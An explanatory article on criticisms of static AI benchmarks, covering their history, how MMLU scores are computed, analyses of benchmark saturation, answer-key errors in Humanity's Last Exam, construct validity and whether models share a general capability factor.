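# Critiques of static AI benchmarks: saturation, mismeasured abilities, hype and alternatives

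## What is a benchmark, and how did benchmarks become the measure of AI progress?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most well-known benchmarks are static, meaning their tasks do not change after release, so models released years apart are tested on the same questions. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and public leaderboards rank systems from rival developers by score. People often base their claims that AI is getting better on these scores.

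Critics object to static AI benchmarks on several grounds. The best models end up with nearly the same score, so the test no longer separates them. A test may not measure the ability it is named after. High scores feed public hype, and a field that rewards little besides higher scores may neglect other work. Weighing these objections requires knowing what a score consists of and why the field came to accept it as a measure of progress.

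### The parts of a benchmark

An AI benchmark has four parts: tasks, reference answers, a metric that turns a system's answers into a number, and a leaderboard. The word "benchmark" came to AI from computer hardware, where standard performance tests helped buyers choose among a growing range of machines, according to *More than Marketing?* (2024).

The test known as MMLU shows how they fit together. It is a multiple-choice exam for language models, the text-producing systems that underlie chatbots. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, assembled 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions by hand from free sources online, among them practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. One high-school mathematics question asks how many numbers are in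 the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers four choices: (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22, (D) 23. The reference answer is B. (Subtracting 25 from 100 gives 75, which is one short because the list includes both ends.)

The examiner gives the model a prompt containing a line that announces multiple-choice questions on the subject, up to five solved examples, and the new question, ending with the word "Answer:". The model computes a probability for each possible continuation, and the examiner counts the most probable of the four letters as the model's choice. For the question above, B earns a point and anything else earns nothing. A model that made the off-by-one slip gets the same mark as one that picked 22 at random, and a lucky guess of B earns the same point as a correct calculation.

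The metric is accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's choice matches the reference answer. For a model $f$ and $n$ questions $x_i$ with reference answers $y_i$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of questions with } f(x_i) = y_i}{n}.$$

Guessing yields 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues also supplied two human baselines, which are scores for a stated group of people on the same test. Crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, got 34.5%. The expert baseline of 89.8% is an estimate, and nobody actually got that score on the whole exam. It combines the results of test-takers at the 95th percentile of real exams with educated guesses for subjects where no such results were available.

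Hendrycks and colleagues posted the leaderboard in the project's public code repository, where they invited developers to submit their models. One version showed that a model's rank did not depend on size alone. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 67.5%, while Gopher, with four times as many, scored 60.0%.

A benchmark doesn't work if the model has already seen the answers. Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and a system can do well on familiar examples by storing them. Researchers therefore split a dataset into a training set, which they use to build the system, and a test set, which they hold back to score it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) explains that a test score is an average over a sample, used to estimate how the system would do on an endless supply of similar questions. The estimate is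 sound if the test data played no part in building the system, the questions are independent draws from one source, and there are enough of them.

MMLU easily has enough. Its test set holds 14,079 questions, so the 43.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for GPT-3, then the largest model of the company OpenAI, carries a sampling error of under one percentage point either way, if one treats the questions as independent draws. (In a single subject with only 100 questions the error is closer to ten points.)

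The separation between training and test data is much less secure than it used to be. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) describes the older practice, in which researchers trained each model from scratch on one portion of a dataset and tested it on the rest. MMLU has no such training set, though it sets aside a few worked examples and 1,540 questions for adjusting a model's settings. Language models learn from vast collections of web text, and outsiders seldom know their exact contents. These collections may include test items or near copies of them, a problem called contamination. MMLU carried this risk from the day of its release because its questions came from free web pages.

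### From punch cards to language models

In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised the Perceptron, a machine that sorted 20-by-20-pixel images into two classes and corrected itself after each mistake. The US Navy paid for the work and presented it to the press the following year. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence" (quoted in Hardt and Recht, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021).

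Other laboratories at the time were also trying to recognize handwritten characters, and each tested its method on its own samples. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, describe how two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had fifty people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, stored the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards, and tested other people's methods on them. One method scored 19.6%, though its inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy. Some of that gap may have come from harder handwriting, but shared data removes this ambiguity when methods are compared, because all of them are tested on the same handwriting. Highleyman later offered copies to anyone who paid for reproduction and postage, but warned that the data was an incomplete and temporary standard. Bledsoe, one of the inventors of the method that scored 19.6%, trained it on characters from forty of the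 writers and tested it on those from the other ten, which Orr and Kang think is probably the first documented training/test split.

The habit did not spread at once. Through the 1960s the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, gave AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remember small demonstrations judged by how much they amazed the audience: "Oh my God it does that?" According to *Why HLT Works* (2015), one prominent sceptic was John Pierce, the Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team behind the first transistor. In 1966 he chaired a committee that reported to the National Academy of Sciences on machine translation, and three years later he complained that researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". Funding shrank in the 1970s, and again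 in the 1980s after a second round of promises. Researchers call such periods AI winters.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe early AI as a set of rival camps, each with its own theory of thinking and its own idea of what would count as progress. Established sciences sort good work from bad through peer review and slow theoretical agreement. AI had no agreed theory of intelligence for reviewers to appeal to, so a programme manager who asked which camp deserved money got a different answer from each, and more expert advice could not solve the problem.

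In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, tied funding for speech research to shared tests. Researchers now call this arrangement the Common Task Framework. Every team receives the same precisely defined task and training data. A neutral examiner, in this case the National Institute of Standards and Technology, withholds the test data and scores every entry by the same metric. An early product was TIMIT, a collection of recordings of 630 speakers reading ten sentences each, which came out on CD-ROM in 1988 already divided into training and test sets.

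A benchmark follows the logic of a controlled experiment. If two systems answer the same questions under the same conditions, one can attribute a difference in their results to the systems (*Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, 2025). A funder could therefore compare a linguist's hand-written rules with a statistician's word counts without deciding which of them was right about language. The speech researcher Kenneth Church, quoted in *Fairness and machine learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021), called the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and added that its charts of progress helped to sell the research to sponsors. The researchers were less pleased at first, and one likened the testing to being back in first grade. But people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, because they could see from the score whether their last change had helped.

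Accounts differ on whether these tests ended the funding shortage or caused it. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says that DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, helped cause an AI winter because the most advanced systems could not beat simple statistical methods. Koch and Peterson say the winter came before the tests, as do Church and Hestness in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (2019), who argue that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time. The dates support this second account, since the DARPA programme that paid for TIMIT began in 1986, when money was already short.

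Benchmarks then spread through the rest of machine learning, and their results began to determine which methods researchers pursued. On the handwritten-digit tests of the 1990s, support vector machines, a rival technique, kept pace with neural networks (systems of many simple connected units, descended from the Perceptron). Barocas and colleagues count this among the reasons interest in neural networks faded. Interest revived with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the annual contest built on it, programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred dog breeds, with five guesses per picture. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network with eight layers, beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points. The best error rate in the contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and most of the field moved to "deep learning", the use of many-layered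 neural networks.

ImageNet programs could only label pictures, but a language model will attempt almost any written question, so benchmark makers began combining many tasks and averaging the results. Models passed the human baseline on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, after about a year. They passed the baseline on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, about as quickly, and MMLU was a reaction to both. People also began to claim more for the scores, since a high average over MMLU's 57 subjects looks like a measurement of general ability, while a score for labelling pictures did not. According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, chief executives now cite their company's MMLU score to shareholders.

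### From a score to a forecast

A score of 90% on MMLU, a test of 14,079 multiple-choice questions, matters to a shareholder because of what they infer from it. They first infer that the model knows law and medicine and can reason about them. From that ability, they infer that the model could help a lawyer or a doctor at work. They then expect models of this kind to change those professions soon, and conclude that it is time to invest, retrain or regulate.

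Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the path from a benchmark score to a decision into finer steps. A result has to hold on fresh questions from the same source, then on other tests of the same task, and then for the task as people ordinarily understand it, before it can support a decision. They borrow a comparison from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who likened such steps to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span makes the bridge unusable however sound the others are. Even the first step can fail: when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set by following the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, though their ranking stayed the same.

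Most critiques of benchmarks challenge the inference from score to ability. When a benchmark is saturated, the top systems score near its ceiling, and a half-point gap between two of them is no reason to call either one more able. Other critics question construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no finite set of tasks can represent something as open-ended as "language understanding", and that names like GLUE's "General Language Understanding Evaluation" overstate what any dataset could measure. Contamination also weakens the inference, since a model that has met the questions before may be recalling the answers.

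Goodhart's law applies to AI benchmarks. It is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for raising it. A school whose budget depends on exam results will drill its pupils for the exam, and the results will rise faster than the pupils' knowledge. AI developers have similar reasons to prepare their models for the tests that customers and investors watch, and they can do so without copying any test questions.

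The step from ability to usefulness depends on predictive validity, the degree to which a test score predicts performance outside the test. Critics who point to human capacities that fixed tests leave out, or to disappointing results in real work, are disputing this step. It can fail even when the score was obtained fairly. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered a million dollars for a program that predicted customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own. A team won in 2009, on data that Netflix had kept secret. Orr and Kang report that the company never put the winning program into service, because it combined 104 algorithms and the gain in accuracy did not justify the engineering. By then Netflix was also streaming films, and what customers watched had become more informative than their star ratings.

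Critics of hype attack the last step, from usefulness to expectations about the future. Coverage of the Perceptron in 1958 leapt from sorting small images to consciousness without any benchmark, so scores are clearly not the only source of inflated forecasts. Wayne's shared tests were partly a response to such claims. Critics now complain that benchmarks encourage them, because a rising line of scores is easy to extend into the future, whether or not the earlier inferences were sound.

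Koch and Peterson accept that benchmarks sped up research, but argue that, in exchange, the field became a monoculture in which one kind of success decides which work gets rewarded. Their objection lies outside the chain, so a benchmark could satisfy every condition on Freiesleben and Zezulka's list and still have that effect.

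## Why do benchmarks stop telling models apart?

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, which left later models plenty of room to show that they were better. By 2024 the best models had passed 90%, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site Codesota. That put them just above the estimated expert baseline and left newer models only a few points in which to show improvement. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version from June 2024, have also climbed, and Codesota puts the top models at about 91%. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, now lists MMLU-Pro under "legacy evaluations" in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

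Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND. Ott and colleagues had already described this pattern in 2022, and warned that scores can mislead once models fit a test's quirks. But they gave no numerical criterion for saturation and did not analyse its causes. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tried to do both.

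### Measuring saturation

Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between 2022 and late 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps, for a total of 60 benchmarks.

They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but far from the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. For example, five models that all score 30% on a mathematics test have not mastered mathematics, and a new training method could make their scores differ again. The definition does not include human performance, because a test can still distinguish between models after they have all outperformed people.

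To put a number on this, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best model's score, $s_1$, with the fifth-best, $s_5$, on a test of $n$ questions:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{0.5}}}$$

$SE$ is the standard error, roughly the gap that luck in the choice of questions would produce between two equally good models. $R$ is the actual gap divided by $SE$. The index $S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with $SE$, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when $S$ is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

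This formula divides by $n^{0.5}$, the square root of the number of questions, where a textbook formula would divide by $n$, so a test with 2,500 questions counts as if it had 50. Suppose the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best 88%. The standard error is then $\sqrt{(0.09 + 0.1056)/50}$, or about 6.3 percentage points. The two-point gap is about a third of that, so $R$ is 0.32 and $S$ is about 0.90, which is very high saturation. If the formula divided by the full 2,500 instead, the same scores would give a standard error of 0.9 points, an $R$ of 2.26 and an $S$ of about 0.006, which is very low saturation.

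Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and they did not want the largest to look unsaturated merely because of their size. Some discount is reasonable, since adding questions does not remove every kind of noise. The wording of the prompt, for example, can also shift a score. But a larger test does detect smaller differences, and there is no particular reason to think the square root is the right discount.

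The formula also overstates the uncertainty because it assumes the two models answered different questions, when they answered the same ones. Suppose the models at 90% and 88% disagree on 100 of the 2,500 questions, and the better one is right on 75 of those. If you flipped a fair coin 100 times, you would get 75 or more heads less than once in a million tries.

The study's own sensitivity check also shows that a benchmark's saturation band depends on how the index is calculated. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order from least to most saturated, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would be identical order). But only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same band, out of five. When they ignored test size altogether, 23.3% stayed in the same band, and when they used the third model instead of the fifth, 48.3% did. They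 stress that most moves were to a neighbouring band, though some were much larger. For example, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, which gives an index of 0.92. Using all 500 questions in the formula lowers the index to 0.14 and moves the benchmark from "very high" to "low".

So the study is a decent guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others. Its main finding, that nearly half are saturated, holds for one setting of the formula.

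The index also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues had no independent estimate of each benchmark's ceiling, so they used the highest score any model had reached. The leading model is therefore always at the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, gets an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues attribute this to stagnation, but LiveBench still falls in the "very high saturation" band.

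### What makes a benchmark saturate?

Akhtar and colleagues tested six common beliefs about which benchmarks last.

| Belief | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | Higher rate for English-only tests, but they are older (48.9 months on average against 32.9) |
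| Human-written tests last longer than machine-generated ones | Expert-written, crowdsourced and synthetic | Expert-written tests less saturated at similar ages; synthetic ones too new to judge |
| Multiple-choice and similar formats saturate faster than free answers | 28 closed, 31 open | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular tests saturate faster | All 60, by age and use | Some support for age; none for popularity once age is taken into account |
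| Varied questions last longer than questions built from a template | 46 varied, 14 templated | No significant difference |

The result on private tests has attracted attention because it is surprising. Developers can't easily train on questions they have never seen, so one would expect secrecy to help. Akhtar and colleagues reject that hypothesis and advise benchmark makers not to rely on private test sets alone. But they had only four private benchmarks. About half of the whole sample was saturated, so if secrecy made no difference at all, one would still find all four private tests unsaturated about 7% of the time. On a simple count, then, even a perfect record for the private tests would have missed the usual 5% standard of significance. The sample was too small to show a benefit, which is a long way from showing that there is none. (Private tests also protect against contamination, and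 that may be worth having even if they saturate just as fast.)

The evidence on age is mixed. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those older than five years. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60, but the trend was not statistically significant. However, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors in a joint regression, which estimates the influence of all the properties at once. A real effect of age could be missing from the raw figures if old and new benchmarks differ in other ways. Still, 60 benchmarks is a small sample for a regression with at least nine properties.

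If age does matter, the reason is unclear. Akhtar and colleagues favour exposure, meaning that developers tune their models against the same fixed test year after year until the scores converge, but they acknowledge that their analysis does not identify the cause. Ordinary progress would produce the same pattern, because someone who wrote a test in 2019 pitched it at that year's models. The cause matters because later scores overstate what models can do if exposure is responsible, but not if progress is.

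The finding about size comes partly from the formula for the index, which includes the number of questions and gives a larger test a lower index for the same scores. For example, top scores of 90% and 88% give an index of 0.98 on a test of 100 questions and 0.36 on one of 250,000. The regression was therefore almost bound to link larger tests with a lower index. The advice to write longer tests is still sound, because small samples are noisy.

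That leaves expert authorship as the most promising protection against saturation. Several expert-written tests, including the ARC-AGI puzzles, still separated models after years of use. Age again complicates the comparison with crowdsourced tests, which were older on average. Experts may also write harder questions.

### Humanity's Last Exam

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to stay ahead of the models with expert questions at the edge of human knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI organised the exam and released it in January 2025. According to Scale Labs, the company's research arm, nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions competed for $500,000 in prizes. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds.

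Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports first scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for OpenAI's o1. These low scores were partly by design, because the organisers had tested every question on leading models and kept those they got wrong. Scores then rose quickly, to around 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In September 2026 the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. A month later Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam with it and reported 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, 64% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 80.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%. The rise from single digits took less than two years, although scores on the refined questions are not directly comparable with those on the original 2,500.

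The exam still separated models when Akhtar and colleagues examined it. The top five models' scores spanned 11.4 percentage points, giving an index of 0.22, or low saturation. But that spread is only 1.23 of the study's standard errors, and elsewhere in the study the researchers require 1.96 before they count two models as different. If the formula used all 2,500 questions instead of the square root of that number, the spread would be 8.7 standard errors, another sign that the square root discounts too much.

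HLE-Diamond also shows how an overall score can hide a tie. Half of its questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on the reasoning half, so the gap between them comes entirely from the knowledge half, where Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58% and GPT-6 Astra scores 50%.

### Wrong answers lower the ceiling

A perfect model can score 100% on a benchmark only if the answer key is right. Scale AI settled on the final 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam in April 2025, after the organisers had removed some that readers had flagged as wrong and some that a web search could answer. In July the research organisation FutureHouse used human experts and AI tools to check the exam's chemistry and biology questions against the published literature. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29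 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full. The organisers partly reproduced the finding and began revising the questions continuously.

The way the organisers picked questions probably made this worse. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and the models can solve 80% of the other 950. Discarding every question where a model's answer matches the key removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions stay, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% to about 21%.

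Chemistry and biology make up about 18% of the exam, so FutureHouse's figure would amount to roughly 5% of all questions if the other subjects were clean. They apparently are not. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through the entire exam and confirmed 668 questions as correct. They repaired another 1,143, which leaves 689 in neither group. On questions that had contained errors, models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points after the repair. (Most of these researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those that the exam ranks.)

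The effect on scores is easy to calculate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for fallible human graders, and the same reasoning applies to a fallible answer key. Let $\theta$ be the share of questions that a model truly answers correctly, $s$ the chance that a correct answer earns a point, and $a$ the chance that an incorrect one does. The model's measured score is

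$$r = s\theta + a(1-\theta).$$

With a perfect key, $s$ is 1, $a$ is 0, and the score equals the true accuracy. If 29% of the key is wrong and a wrong answer almost never happens to match it, then $s$ is 0.71 and $a$ is about 0, so a flawless chemist would get 71%. Two models whose true accuracies are 90% and 80% would get 64% and 57%. The gap shrinks from ten points to seven, and scores in the middle of the range are also noisier, so detecting the gap with the same confidence would take almost four times as many questions.

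Models can therefore get similar scores well below 100% and have no real room to improve. Someone looking only at the leaderboard would mistake this for stagnation and wait for a better model to score higher. In the example, a model that scored above 71% would be matching wrong answers in the answer key, either because it made the same mistakes as the question writers or because it had seen the key.

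Many benchmarks besides Humanity's Last Exam have faults. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, including mislabelled answers, ambiguous questions and contamination. They also cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, rejects some solutions that work.

### When is saturation good news?

A benchmark can check that models are good enough at a skill even if it can't rank them, as a driving test does for drivers. Akhtar and colleagues argue that if a test is valid and measures a clearly defined skill, scores that converge near the ceiling may mean that models have mastered it. A buyer who needs that skill can then choose between the models on price or speed.

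A score near the ceiling is weaker evidence of mastery than it looks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, grouped into families of four closely related versions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related versions. Most of that drop comes from compounding, since a model that fails at random on 3% of prompts gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time. The drop still matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised.

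The stricter scoring also separated the models more clearly. Single-attempt scores had put the top five within two points of each other, while the consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The prompts had not changed, so the single-attempt scores were close at least partly because of the scoring rule.

Other ways of spreading out the scores are less informative. CritPt has 70 research-level physics questions, but Artificial Analysis uses only 40, having dropped the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on those 40 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both would still solve the other 30, their scores on the full set would be about 84% and 78%. Dropping the easy questions widens the gap from six points to eleven and saves money, but it adds no information about which model is better at physics.

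When a model scores 90% on MMLU, the remaining errors could be the model's or the answer key's. The test is long enough to detect quite small differences between models, but a leaderboard doesn't show how many of the errors come from each source. To find out, someone has to take the questions that the best models still miss and check each answer.

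## Do benchmark scores measure the abilities they are named after?

Correcting every wrong answer in MMLU's key would make a model's score accurate, but it wouldn't show whether answering the questions takes "language understanding", the ability in the test's full name. This is a question of construct validity, a term psychologists introduced in the 1950s for tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

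An accurate score can still mislead readers about what a program can do. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy. Most of the collapsed lungs in its training images belonged to patients who already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, and the program had learned to spot the drain. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed those images, so the original score would have been of little use to a hospital trying to find untreated patients.

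### From a word to a number

*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides measurement into four levels, adapted from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. For "mathematical ability", this includes quick arithmetic, finding proofs and turning a muddled practical problem into an equation. A schoolteacher and a research mathematician would weigh these differently. The systematised concept is the explicit definition that a test maker chooses from these meanings, along with the observable signs that will count as evidence. The instrument is whatever records those signs, such as questions and a scoring rule, and the measurement is the resulting number.

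GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, narrows mathematical reasoning to word problems that a schoolchild could solve in several steps of basic arithmetic. The observable sign of this ability is a correct final answer. The instrument is the set of problems plus a rule that gives a point when the model's answer matches the reference answer, and the measurement is the percentage of problems answered correctly, say 92%.

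Validity can fail at each step, starting with the definition, which may leave out what people care about or differ from the one they have in mind. The MATH paper, which introduces a set of competition problems, refers to "problem-solving abilities", while the FrontierMath paper, which introduces a much harder test, discusses AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. A model could do well by one definition and badly by the other without either test being faulty. Wallach and colleagues think most AI researchers go straight from a loose idea to a dataset. They want test makers to write down the definition first, because teachers, users and regulators can debate a definition much more easily than scoring code.

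A benchmark may also fail to match the definition of the ability it is meant to measure. A model with sound arithmetic can get a GSM8K word problem wrong because it misread the story. The AIME, an American mathematics competition also used to test models, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that people can handle on paper. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers. Scoring rules can distort results even more. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The study found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks.

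Finally, scores on the same benchmark can depend on how testers run it. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator, but the benchmark doesn't include one, so testers who don't provide one are running a harder test.

Wallach and colleagues list seven ways to check validity after the fact, several of which involve comparing scores with something else. On some mathematics benchmarks, for example, scores rise and fall with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data. A pupil who can add 23 and 18 can also add 27 and 16, even if they have rarely seen the number 27. If a model can't, its score partly reflects how familiar it is with the numbers in the questions.

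The four levels help locate a disagreement but don't settle it. Wallach and colleagues concede that nobody can say exactly when a test is valid enough, but they say the evidence should be stronger when more depends on the result.

### What 445 benchmark papers reveal

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark makers take this kind of care. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for keywords related to language model benchmarks, which left 2,189. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to remove the clearly irrelevant ones, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire about the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

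Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure. Bean and colleagues judged about half of those definitions to be contested, meaning that experts use the same word, such as "harmlessness", in different ways. (They report 47.8%, but the tallies in their appendix put contested definitions slightly in the majority, at 225 to 203.) Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from easily available data. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

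Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, which help show whether one model's lead could be due to chance.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so another team might well have applied the label "contested" differently. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. A paper that omits a validity argument may still describe a valid test, although its readers have less reason to think so.

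Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, and tried them out on GSM8K.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K fares |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Clear definition, but no separate scores for reading comprehension and logical reasoning |
| Measure only that ability | Arithmetic slips can hide sound reasoning, and the test has no built-in calculator |
| Choose representative questions | Varied problems, which people checked, but no reworded versions |
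| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | No reused data |
| Prepare for contamination | No questions held back; models later did markedly worse on new problems of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | Large sample and repeated runs, with the spread of results |
| Analyse the errors | Not done by the makers, though later researchers did it |
| Justify the test's validity | Comparison with other sets of problems, but little on how they relate to reasoning in general |

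They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics. People go wrong when they treat a score on "math problems" as a score for "logical reasoning".

Eriksson and colleagues collected about 110 papers from 2014 to 2024 that are mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. More than half of the papers date from 2023 or later. Their writers include sociologists, economists, philosophers and security researchers. Eriksson and colleagues sort the complaints into nine groups, one of which is weak construct validity. For example, researchers who examined four benchmarks for fairness in language models found that all four were badly unclear about what they measured, with terms such as "stereotype" left undefined.

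They looked only for critical papers, so their collection can't show how common the faults are. Bean and colleagues' sample is better for that because it included benchmarks whether or not anyone had criticized them.

### Can a finite test stand for a general ability?

"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark", by Raji and colleagues, makes a more radical objection. Better definitions and statistics would improve a test of school mathematics, but Raji and colleagues think no benchmark can measure something as broad as general language understanding. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, the *Sesame Street* puppet, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. After walking through several rooms, he finds a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

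Raji and colleagues argue that benchmark makers choose their tasks unsystematically. The team behind GLUE asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and discarded many because of licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for another purpose. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States and 1% from China. Raji and colleagues think adding tasks would not fix the problem, because understanding language takes knowledge of the world, which has no natural limit.

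An opinion poll of a thousand people can represent millions of voters if the pollster draws them at random from the electorate, so a benchmark's finite size can't be the whole problem. Benchmark makers can't sample this way because nobody has a list of all the things people do with language. A GLUE with a hundred tasks would still be a collection of what some researchers found interesting and easy to score. This version of the argument allows for narrower tests, and Raji and colleagues themselves favour benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, where one can say what a representative sample would be.

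One reply is that the choice of tasks hardly matters in practice, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Pairs of benchmarks from different subject areas were correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as pairs from the same area (0.79). *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a similar result from Ilić and Gignac, who found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models.

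Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people more than a century ago. Children who did well in one kind of mental test usually did well in others, and Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, *g*, lay behind the scores. If models have a similar factor, almost any varied set of tasks, even a haphazard one, will rank them in roughly the right order. Epoch AI's capabilities index relies on this idea. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale, so that a model's expected score depends on how far its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty.

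The correlations are evidence against the strongest reading of Raji and colleagues, because a model's score in mathematics helps predict how it will do on a programming test. But the correlations don't show what the common factor is.

### What is the common factor?

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate because newer models do better on both, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. Language models have grown over time, and newer ones usually have more training data and more money behind them. If two tests each have a correlation of 0.85 with a model's release date and nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at $0.85 \times 0.85$, or about 0.72, which is almost exactly Epoch AI's median correlation. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart inflates the correlations, since such models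 differ on almost any task.

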